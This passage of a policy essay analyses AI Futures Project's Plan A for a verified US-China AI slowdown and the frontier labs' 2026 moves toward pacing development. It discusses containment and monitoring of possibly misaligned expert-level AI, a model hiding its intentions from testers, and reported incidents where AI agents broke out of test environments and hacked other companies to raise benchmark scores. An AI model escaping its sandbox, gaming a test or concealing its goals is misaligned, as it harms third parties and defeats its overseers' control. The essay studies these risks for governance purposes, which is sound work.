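| C | Slows down by a few months for safety | Tries to keep some of its lead | Race kept and won |
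| B | Slows down a little more | Holds China back with strict export controls, cyber sabotage or even military strikes | Race kept and won |
| A | Slows down for about ten years | Agrees with China that both will do so, and that each can check the other | Race ended by a stated mechanism |
| S | Shuts frontier development down | Agrees with China that both will do so | Race ended, if the deal includes a way to enforce it |

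Most of the hopeful futures of 2024 and 2025 that kept the race would fit into the first three rows. Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety is close to Plan C, and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, with its cyberattacks on China, is a version of Plan B. The MIRI draft treaty is a detailed version of Plan S.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies are only about six months ahead of Chinese ones, so Plan C could gain only a few months, which he considers far too little. In a late July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says he expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. A model working against them might also hide this until it no longer needed to, so they couldn't rely on tests to determine when they had finished.

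None of the five plans has the United States slowing down alone in the hope that China will follow. Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, and later that year his group turned to rules for American companies.

### Why China would agree

In the scenario, alarming events persuade the American government that it can't control AI while the race continues. Analysts still warn that China would gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slowed down alone, so the president proposes a joint slowdown. China agrees partly because it has similar fears, and partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.

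China would gain a lot from Plan A. Tom Davidson gives the scenario's figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's AI compute, China 8% and everyone else 12%. By 2040, the split is 35%, 20% and 45%. China also gets the leading American companies' methods, because the deal requires them to publish their research. If the deal then broke down, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than before the deal, and Davidson fears that its victory would probably produce a single global dictator. He still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship.

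The deal may benefit China without benefiting its leaders. One reader in AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan pointed out that it would make ordinary Chinese citizens much richer while reducing the power of Xi Jinping and his circle. Someone replied that losing the race to the United States would put those leaders in more danger of losing power, or even their lives. But the same person conceded that they seem to see AI as merely an important economic and military technology, as the American government does, so this argument will persuade them only once they believe that superintelligence is close.

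In another extract from the July interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo compares the deal to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Their staffs were in constant contact, even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials working together in the same way, instead of signing a treaty and going home. The comparison also fits a deal that may not last, since the wartime alliance broke down soon after the war.

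### Four principles

Kokotajlo summarises Plan A in four principles:

1. **Buy time.** Both countries ban rapid recursive self-improvement, so that AI gets better each year at something closer to its historical pace.
2. **Make research transparent.** Companies publish what happens in the data centers where they train models, including their algorithms. Customers' conversations stay private.
3. **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries reach the frontier, so that no chief executive or president has a monopoly.
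4. **Keep progress reversible.** If the deal fails, the two countries destroy the data centers they have built since it began.

The first two principles would largely achieve the third, because other companies could catch up if the leaders went slowly and published their methods. Publication would also help outside scientists judge whether a model was safe, or whether its owner had trained it to favour a political candidate. Each country would regulate its own companies and could see what the others were doing.

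### Finding the chips and watching them

Both governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centers too large to hide, and sales records would help trace the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo's team expects governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. 80,000 Hours says about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in data centers large enough to declare.

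The chips would go into data centers open to inspectors from the US and China, and perhaps from other countries such as Singapore and Switzerland. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours estimates that the hardware would initially cost several billion dollars and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Data centers that only served customers could have slow connections between their chips, as in the MIRI draft.

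Someone breaking the deal might try to train a model on ordinary devices instead of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports the plan's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest training run so far on scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

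The missing 1.5% of AI chips is a bigger worry. In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, AI Futures Project assumes China's secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029. If China owns 8% of these, the secret project has about 3% of China's chips, so this branch seems to allow for more cheating than the 1.5% figure implies.

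One reader was baffled that such a project would need more than ten years to do what leading companies had been about to do in one. Most of the explanation is the shortage of chips. Kokotajlo's rough estimate in the Lawfare interview is that research with a tenth of the compute goes about three times more slowly. The secret project has 200 times less compute than researchers elsewhere had before the deal, so it is slower by a factor of about

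$$3^{\log_{10} 200} \approx 12.5$$

and a year's work takes more than twelve years. Better algorithms from elsewhere could shorten this.

To win, the project would have to stay hidden and progress fast enough. AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at under 10% and concludes that China wouldn't find it worth trying. A reader replied that China would benefit even if the project failed, because the deal would still slow America down. That seems a good reason for China to sign the deal but a poor reason to cheat on it, since getting caught could end the American slowdown.

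### A ceiling that both countries raise

From the early 2030s, existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train better models in the monitored data centers, up to a capability ceiling. The United States and China raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when AI is as good as the top human experts in almost every field, but faster and cheaper.

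They choose this level because they expect to be able to contain such an AI even if it is misaligned. The data centers' connections to the outside world are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch each model and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander accepts that none of this would hold a superintelligence.

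Enormous numbers of expert-level AIs then work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve it alone in ten years, but he thinks a few years might be enough with the help of a billion trustworthy AIs thinking at 100 times human speed. If the problem was still unsolved, the pause could continue.

Some readers doubted that people would still be in charge after years of living with millions of such AIs. One reply was that if containment couldn't work at expert level, the two countries would need to pause at a lower level. But they would have to discover that containment fails before reaching expert level, and Kokotajlo himself warns that a misaligned AI might hide its intentions.

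Most people wouldn't experience the deal as a slowdown. 80,000 Hours describes economic growth of about 85% by 2032–33, after which countries cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Alexander describes a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. These numbers depend on robots that can build and run factories, and one reader who had worked in industry expected that to take much longer. The deal doesn't depend on growth this fast. If expert-level AI did even a fraction of what the scenario describes, it would weaken the argument that delay leads to more deaths.

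### The expected breakdown sets the pace

Alexander opposes an even longer slowdown, though the two countries could presumably agree to one. His main reason is that the deal would probably fall apart before the slowdown ended. New START has expired, and he notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project might also catch up after a decade or more. Eventually, better chips and algorithms would let someone train a dangerous model on so little hardware that inspectors couldn't find it. Other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, would continue in the meantime. He concludes that the two countries should go as fast as they safely can and get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

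Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the team puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6.3% a year, which gives these chances of the deal surviving:

| Years after the deal begins | Chance that it is still working |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72% |
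| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 50 | 4% |

The risk probably wouldn't stay constant. It might fall if officials came to trust one another, or rise if a new president wanted to leave the deal. But if the numbers are close to these, a plan that needs 50 years is very likely to fail.

Plan A therefore only pauses the race. While the deal holds, neither country is trying to beat the other, but both need to finish the work on alignment before the race resumes. How long they can delay superintelligence depends on how soon they expect a defection. The pause has no fixed end, so researchers can in principle take more time, but the longer they take, the more likely the deal is to break before they finish. Alexander thinks this pressure would ease only around 2040, when governments would trust aligned AIs enough to give them the final say over nuclear weapons and the deal itself. After that, he would happily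 wait until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs advised it.

This argument for hurrying assumes that researchers need better AI more than time. If people could make steady progress on alignment with the models they already have, a deal that made AI development very slow would have been worth making even if it collapsed after 20 years. The world might also become a better place to develop AI. One reader thought the great powers could be as friendly in 2126 as France and Germany are now.

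Expecting the deal to break down could also make it break down sooner. In the earlier stag hunt, a country races if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. An annual breakdown risk of about 6% is well below that, but a crisis over Taiwan could convince each side that the other was about to leave the deal, and so make it want to leave first.

### Data centers that a rival can destroy

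The longer the deal lasted, the more chips there would be for a new race. Davidson compares them to dry tinder piling up inside a city while people hold back a fire at its gates. From the scenario's figures, he calculates that compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that ten times as much compute would make research about three times as fast, while Davidson uses five times, a figure he also attributes to the team. The table shows how long a burst of recursive self-improvement would take if the same burst would have taken a year in 2030.

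| When the deal breaks | Compute compared with 2030 | If ten times the compute is 3 times as fast | If it is 5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 4.5 days | 14 hours |

In the comments on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, one reader objects that some experiments take a fixed time, no matter how many chips a researcher has. So the figures for 2040 are probably too extreme, but even six weeks would leave governments little time to react.

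Plan A's solution is to make the new data centers easy for the other side to destroy. They would contain kill switches that either country could use, and their chips would run only while the rival kept sending encrypted permission. In case someone sabotaged the switches, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could then seize or wreck its rival's data centers without attacking the rival's own territory. A reader pointed out that Mongolia's electricity grid is tiny, and the reply was that data centers on this scale would need new power stations wherever they were.

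Both countries would keep in storage the chips they had owned before the deal. Destroying all the others would return the ratio of American to Chinese compute from less than 2 to 1 to about 10 to 1, and any new race would go at roughly its old speed. Kokotajlo's team calls this threat mutually assured compute destruction. It is closely related to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed as a deterrent. The team agreed to cite their work after Hendrycks complained that the scenario hadn't mentioned it. The MIRI researchers had mentioned remote shutdown only as an option, whereas Plan A includes it from the start.

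Davidson doubts that it would work. Inspectors might take days to detect a violation, and by then the violator could have copied its model elsewhere or flown in troops to defend the data centers. Adding more countries would also complicate the deal. If Europe put some of its data centers near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

Even a government that could quickly destroy a cheating rival's data centers might hold back for fear of losing its own in retaliation, as in nuclear deterrence. Both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, that would mean destroying most of the physical economy. A president might reasonably want a few days to decide, and that could be too long.

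Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centers of any country that broke the deal, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible. But a false alarm could then wreck two economies, and the plan exists because people can't yet trust AI with such decisions.

### Fewer chips and better software

It seems odd for Plan A to respond to the risk of collapse by hurrying, especially when that means accumulating the chips that would make a collapse so dangerous. Davidson would instead have governments stop the building of AI chips and chip factories, and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. If that went badly, they could add chips later. Governments that started with chips would find it much harder to change their minds, because few would agree to destroy thousands of valuable data centers.

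Plan A relies on chips because they are probably the safer way to improve AI. With plenty of compute, developers can run very large models that reason in text people can read. More efficient models might reason in "neuralese", internal streams of numbers that nobody can easily interpret. Software is also easier for a secret project to copy. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, and thinks the AI Futures Project isn't either.

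A participant in the online discussion proposed a variant called Plan A*. Governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips and accept that algorithms would keep improving, though more slowly for lack of compute. The participant thought that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years. Someone replied that Plan A* was one of about five plans that could compete with the scenario's version.

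Another critic imagined how regulating algorithms might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a new training method, and academics notice that its model seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are also dealing with complaints about biased European models and a floating data center that harms fish. By the time they look into the Indian method, companies in Europe and America have copied it. The critic doubted that such regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, and was much more confident that governments could control chip factories.

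### Could better algorithms escape a limit on chips?

Progress in algorithms would be a problem for Plan A even if inspectors found almost every chip. Suppose again that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A secret project with 200 times less compute than legitimate researchers had before the deal would make up the difference in

$$\log_3(200) \approx 4.8$$

years. If regulators halved the rate of progress, it would take nearly ten years, and to make it take 20 they would have to cut the rate to about a quarter. This assumes that the project could use every improvement. One participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, in which case a small project would benefit much less.

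Kokotajlo's team hopes that publication will slow algorithmic progress, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its rivals can use immediately. The effect may be weak, since researchers like to publish and some might work harder if they could. According to a comment in the discussion, Romeo Dean, a member of the team, conceded on the podcast Buying Into the Singularity that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation. Regulators could forbid companies to use the most dangerous methods, but as Davidson points out, anyone who broke the deal could then adopt all of them at once.

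A critic in the discussion wanted secrecy instead of transparency. Researchers would need security clearance to learn about advanced methods, governments would punish anyone who spread them, and American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories. Another participant replied that both governments would then know about any algorithm efficient enough to run on hidden chips, and each could use it without the other finding out. The critic agreed that this would probably end in extinction within three years, but argued that secrecy might delay the discovery of such an algorithm.

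Secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. But neither approach protects anyone once someone discovers how to build superintelligence on a small number of chips. Counting chips would then no longer help inspectors, and a country would have to rely on its rival's fear of losing control.

### A longer halt

Some supporters of Plan S would destroy many of the world's AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that print them. One critic of Plan A estimated that rebuilding all this and training frontier models again would take 10 to 20 years. If the deal collapsed, governments would have that long to negotiate another, so there would be much less reason to hurry. The AI Futures Project team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but they weren't sure.

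Their main worry was a secret project with 100,000 chips. In Plan A's world, the legitimate companies would be far ahead of it. In a world without advanced AI, the project might need algorithms only 10 or 100 times better to come within a few years of superintelligence. The critic replied that the chips would probably wear out after about five years, and that spies would probably discover the project. Even a very capable AI would need factories and robots to take over the world, and in Plan A's world billions of robots would already be there for it to use.

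This is a strong reply, and it makes the choice between the two plans depend largely on politics. Dismantling the chip industry would also affect phones, cars and hospitals, which need advanced chips too. The scenario's own brief version of Plan S seems to avoid this problem by letting chip factories expand, but another reader noticed that this would make the race much faster when the halt ended.

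### People who doubt the premise

Alexander expects the economist Tyler Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen to complain about any slowdown. He replies that even with its slowdown, Plan A would bring faster growth than the future they envision, with cures for cancer by 2035. He accepts that if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong and the plan hardly matters. Better verification wouldn't persuade someone who expects that future, because there would be nothing to verify.

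The date of superintelligence is uncertain. Kokotajlo's own median estimate moved from 2027 to 2030 and then back to about 2028. But a person can doubt the scenario's timetable and still want to limit compute. One commenter on Davidson's article thinks current language models learn new skills too slowly to set off an explosion of progress, but still worries that human researchers might one day find something more dangerous to run on the chips bought with revenue from those models.

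Friedman has a different complaint, that a scenario meant to test a policy shouldn't assume the political change the policy depends on. That is fair, especially since a deal this intrusive would need support from several presidents in a row. Alexander answers that governments change course in a crisis and then turn to whatever plan is ready. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on the plan before its publication, worries that presenting it as a way out of a race with China reinforces the idea that there is a race to win. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, but that his team had wanted to start from what policymakers in Washington already believed.

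The team thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen. Friedman reports that individual members gave it a 3–15% chance, and 80,000 Hours reports 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. By August, Lawfare reported, Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% after an OpenAI model broke out of a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He had also lowered his estimate for Plan D from 30% to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if governments adopted Plan A, there would be roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combined with his 18% estimate, that implies about a 15% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

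## February to October 2026: Frontier developers ask to be slowed down

While Kokotajlo and his colleagues were working out what governments should do about AI companies, several of those companies came to think someone might have to slow them down. Anthropic went furthest, although it began the year moving in the opposite direction.

### Anthropic gives up pausing alone

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause on its own. Its main reason was that rivals wouldn't stop too. If one careful developer paused and the others carried on, the least careful would end up in front, and the world might be less safe.

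Amodei explained a second problem with such promises in a footnote to his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A company that adopts a rigid list of safety requirements, he wrote, will probably spend 95% of its compliance effort on ones that hardly matter, and find that the list omits some of the biggest risks. That is a good reason to revise the list, but it doesn't explain why a company should keep training when it can't meet a requirement that does matter. The case for dropping the pause therefore depends mostly on the argument about rivals.

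Anthropic had promised to go slow whatever other developers did, but its new position was closer to going slow if they did too. OpenAI's 2026 statement of principles had similarly left out the company's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful rival. These changes removed two of the few commitments that might have slowed AI development.

Anthropic still wanted a slowdown to be possible, and said in June that having the option to slow or pause frontier AI development would be good for the world. But at that point nobody could use such an option, because there was no way to slow several companies at once.

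### Tests before release

*Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for less than that. Amodei compares frontier models to airliners, which must pass a regulator's tests before they can carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

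Anthropic published a legislative proposal with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, large developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop them from choosing a lenient one.

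This is a race-regulating rule. Amodei describes a power over deployment. If deployment means release to customers, a company could still use a blocked model to help build the next one, as in the earlier example of three-month testing. Testing for automated research would at least let the government know when that was happening.

Amodei still wanted to win the race against adversaries abroad, by having democracies share chips and chip-making machines among themselves and deny them to those adversaries. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. At the late-2026 rate, time horizons would double ten times in three years, a thousandfold difference, so the comparison may not be far-fetched. He acknowledged that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than airliners, and that governments might then need stronger measures than these.

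### A letter asking for tools

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had got out of a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had been trying to score better on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI development so that society had time to strengthen its defences.

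A week after the disclosure, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for a joint slowdown didn't exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

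The employees asked for tools to verify a slowdown, but not yet for a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as ones for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The 2023 open letter had called for an immediate pause without explaining how anyone would verify it.

That made the letter easier to sign. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. So did Dean Ball, who had objected in 2025 that a call to prohibit superintelligence came without a plan. By then he was working at OpenAI, and he wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary but that it would be negligent not to plan how to carry one out. Musk's xAI was the obvious absence. A count by Andrew Trask, made on the evening of publication and based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, gives a rough idea of how far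 support extended:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Most employees didn't sign, though as Mowshowitz points out, the share was much higher among the best-known researchers.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic cited its June research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It had made a similar concession in February 2023 but still hadn't said how fast would be too fast.

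Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, thought the letter was too mild. The signatories proposed using the extra time for "security measures" and "oversight", and Soares doubts that either would restrain a self-improving superintelligence. He added that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was 2% or 90%. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was deliberately vague so that people with different fears could all sign. Accepting vagueness to gain signatures seems reasonable for a request this modest, but the letter would be a poor basis for deciding when a slowdown should begin or end, because the signatories may have agreed on very little about either.

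The letter didn't delay any capability, but it may have made the companies more confident that their rivals would slow down too, because hundreds of those rivals' employees had publicly said they wanted the option. Cooperation in a stag hunt requires that confidence. Kokotajlo became more optimistic about a good outcome largely because of the letter.

### Amodei asks for a slower pace

In January, Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that companies must improve their models more slowly, and he gives two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents in the Hugging Face incident had worked together single-mindedly on attacks that nobody had asked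 for. He feared that equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he thought every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

He still thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very effectively, so using them to study the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that researchers can learn a lot from today's models about what goes wrong. Grace had set out this argument for saving a delay until it is most useful in 2022, and it is reasonable for alignment research but weaker for verification. Governments could have spent those three years learning to track chips and inspect training runs without waiting for better models, and the July letter shows that they had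 hardly started.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach a critical level. He doesn't say how much slower companies would have to go, but it is easy to estimate. If a capability is *T* months away at the present speed, and developers want it to arrive *G* months later than that, they have to go at

$$\frac{T}{T+G}$$

of their present speed. Suppose the critical level is as close as the attack he fears, at 6 to 12 months. To gain one year, developers would have to slow to between a third and a half of their current rate. To gain two, they would have to slow to between a fifth and a third. Amodei promises that progress will "still seem fast", and at half speed that would be true, since METR's time horizons would grow almost as fast as their average since 2019.

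His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team from an outside organisation such as METR the kind of access an employee has. The team checks that the company is keeping its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished ones. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
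3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't slow development but makes the second step more practical. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of catching it in time is above one half, and an evaluator inside the company is much more likely to notice an undeclared training run than one who only reads its reports. In November, Amodei outlined a law for the second step.

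At least one rival also took the first step, within about two months. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups, including METR. Developers can still limit what evaluators tell the public, as Anthropic did when it redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, backed Amodei's call. Musk had also signed the 2023 letter, then launched xAI four months later. Altman said on television on 29 September that OpenAI was already pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". The companies had a chance to reach an agreement at the White House the same day.

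### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that Tuesday. The company signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the new term, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

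webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of checks:

1. It monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and makes sure they don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
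4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no company faces a legal penalty for ignoring it. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) found that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

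None of the accord's signatories agreed to go slower. An auditor might find a problem serious enough to delay a training run, but the company would decide whether to stop. The day before, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI had suggested a stricter rule that the accord doesn't include. Developers would have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. Such a rule could slow development because it applies to development itself.

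Trump opposed a slowdown. He said that he would "never stifle" the technology and that there would be no second place in the competition with China. He also said that he saw little reason to do much with Beijing because the United States was leading, although the two governments had agreed the week before on a channel for AI incidents.

The table puts the accord beside the earlier proposals.

| Document | Are rivals' speeds fixed? | Must one side stay ahead? | Does a capability arrive later for all? | What if someone defects? | Verdict |
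|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June | No, chip controls slow adversaries | Yes, the democracies | No | Regulators block the release | Race kept and regulated at home, kept and won abroad |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | No | No | Not yet | No answer yet | Race kept for now, with a request for the means to slow it |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September | No | The United States should keep its lead | Only if steps two and three happen | Evaluators would notice | Race kept and regulated, until companies or governments take the later steps |
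| White House accord, September | No answer | Yes, according to Trump | No | No penalty | Race kept and regulated, by the companies themselves |

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) records that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. Outside critics wanted more. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race dynamics that lead developers to make unsafe decisions, all of which the accord leaves for later.

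### The pauses that did happen

Some companies did stop work in these months, without any agreement.

OpenAI was the first to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the "critical" level for hacking ability in its own safety rules. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slowed Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August a wider pause in frontier training and a shift of resources towards safety. The pause covered some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning and lasted two weeks. By 1 September, OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and described the safeguards for its release in *Path to Astra*.

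The next pause went further. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the newspaper Beijing Business Today (北京商报), reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the company decided to abandon that training run and start a new one. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept working. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

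Anthropic found in a review that its models had broken out of outside companies' test environments. It moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, froze some of its reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. Then, on 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of safety concerns.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long |
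|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Until safeguards were ready; OpenAI described them on 1 September |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning on frontier models | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, plus the work lost in one training run |
| Anthropic, late summer | Non-essential training | Unclear |
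| OpenAI, from 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November |

The September pause is the most interesting of these because it stopped training and much of the internal use of existing models, instead of only delaying a release. It slowed development at one frontier developer for 11 days. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to the testing rule in the first section, since it moved a release date and left researchers free to work on a replacement.

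No rival appears to have paused because OpenAI did; Anthropic's partial pause was a response to its own incidents. Rivals don't appear to have gained much either. At METR's late-2026 rate, time horizons grow by about 7% in 11 days and 9% in two weeks, and a competitor could gain that much in a good month. OpenAI did consider its pause costly, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), and said in November that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. But investors didn't abandon the company, which was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion while the September pause was still in force.

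### Can a company slow down alone?

In almost everything they said that year, the companies claimed that a frontier developer can't stop alone. Anthropic relied on this claim in February. The employees included it in their letter, and one of them, OpenAI's Leo Gao, put it more strongly, saying that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally and that survival therefore depends on coordination. OpenAI's pauses refute the claim if it is taken literally, because the company stopped training its best models twice in two months and was still a frontier developer afterwards.

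OpenAI had two reasons for those pauses that it wouldn't have for a longer slowdown. Its staff knew about the danger rather than only suspecting it, and part of the harm from carrying on would have fallen on OpenAI itself. A company whose agents hack other businesses can expect lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps new laws. In Grace's games, a danger to the builder makes holding back worthwhile even for a builder who is entirely selfish. The pauses are therefore little evidence of whether a company would stop for a danger that fell mostly on other people, or one that its staff could only suspect.

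The other is that they were short. If one company stops for *t* months while its rivals continue at the late-2026 rate, the rivals' time horizons grow by a factor of

$$2^{t/3.6}$$

That factor is 1.07 for 11 days, about 3 for six months, about 10 for one year and about 100 for two years. Amodei wants an extra year or two. If only one company took that extra time, its models could do only a tenth or a hundredth as much as its competitors' by this measure, and it would probably lose the customers who pay for its safety research.

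A company can slow down alone for some weeks, and perhaps for a few months if it is well ahead, but the year or more that Amodei has in mind does seem to require other companies to slow down too. Slowing one company is also different from slowing the frontier. If OpenAI stops and a rival is a month behind, the world gets the next capability at most a month later, however long OpenAI waits. Anthropic's February argument is right about this, but it is less convincing as a reason to drop its pause promise entirely. Anthropic could have kept a promise to stop for a month or two, and by the end of September its main rival had done roughly that much without promising anything.

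Rivals may not be allowed to agree on a pause either. Competition law generally forbids companies to coordinate on holding back their products. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust problems when he signed the July letter, and Amodei says that some of the coordination in his second step is legally difficult and needs government support. This is a better argument for government action than the claim that nobody can stop alone. Even if all the companies wanted to slow down, they might still need permission from the president, who promised on 29 September never to stifle AI.

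### Who would benefit from a slowdown

It is convenient for a company to believe that it can't slow down unless everyone else does, because it can then keep training while asking for restraint. When Amodei published his June essay, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance and of using frightening futures as marketing. The September essay came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu notes that the company's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

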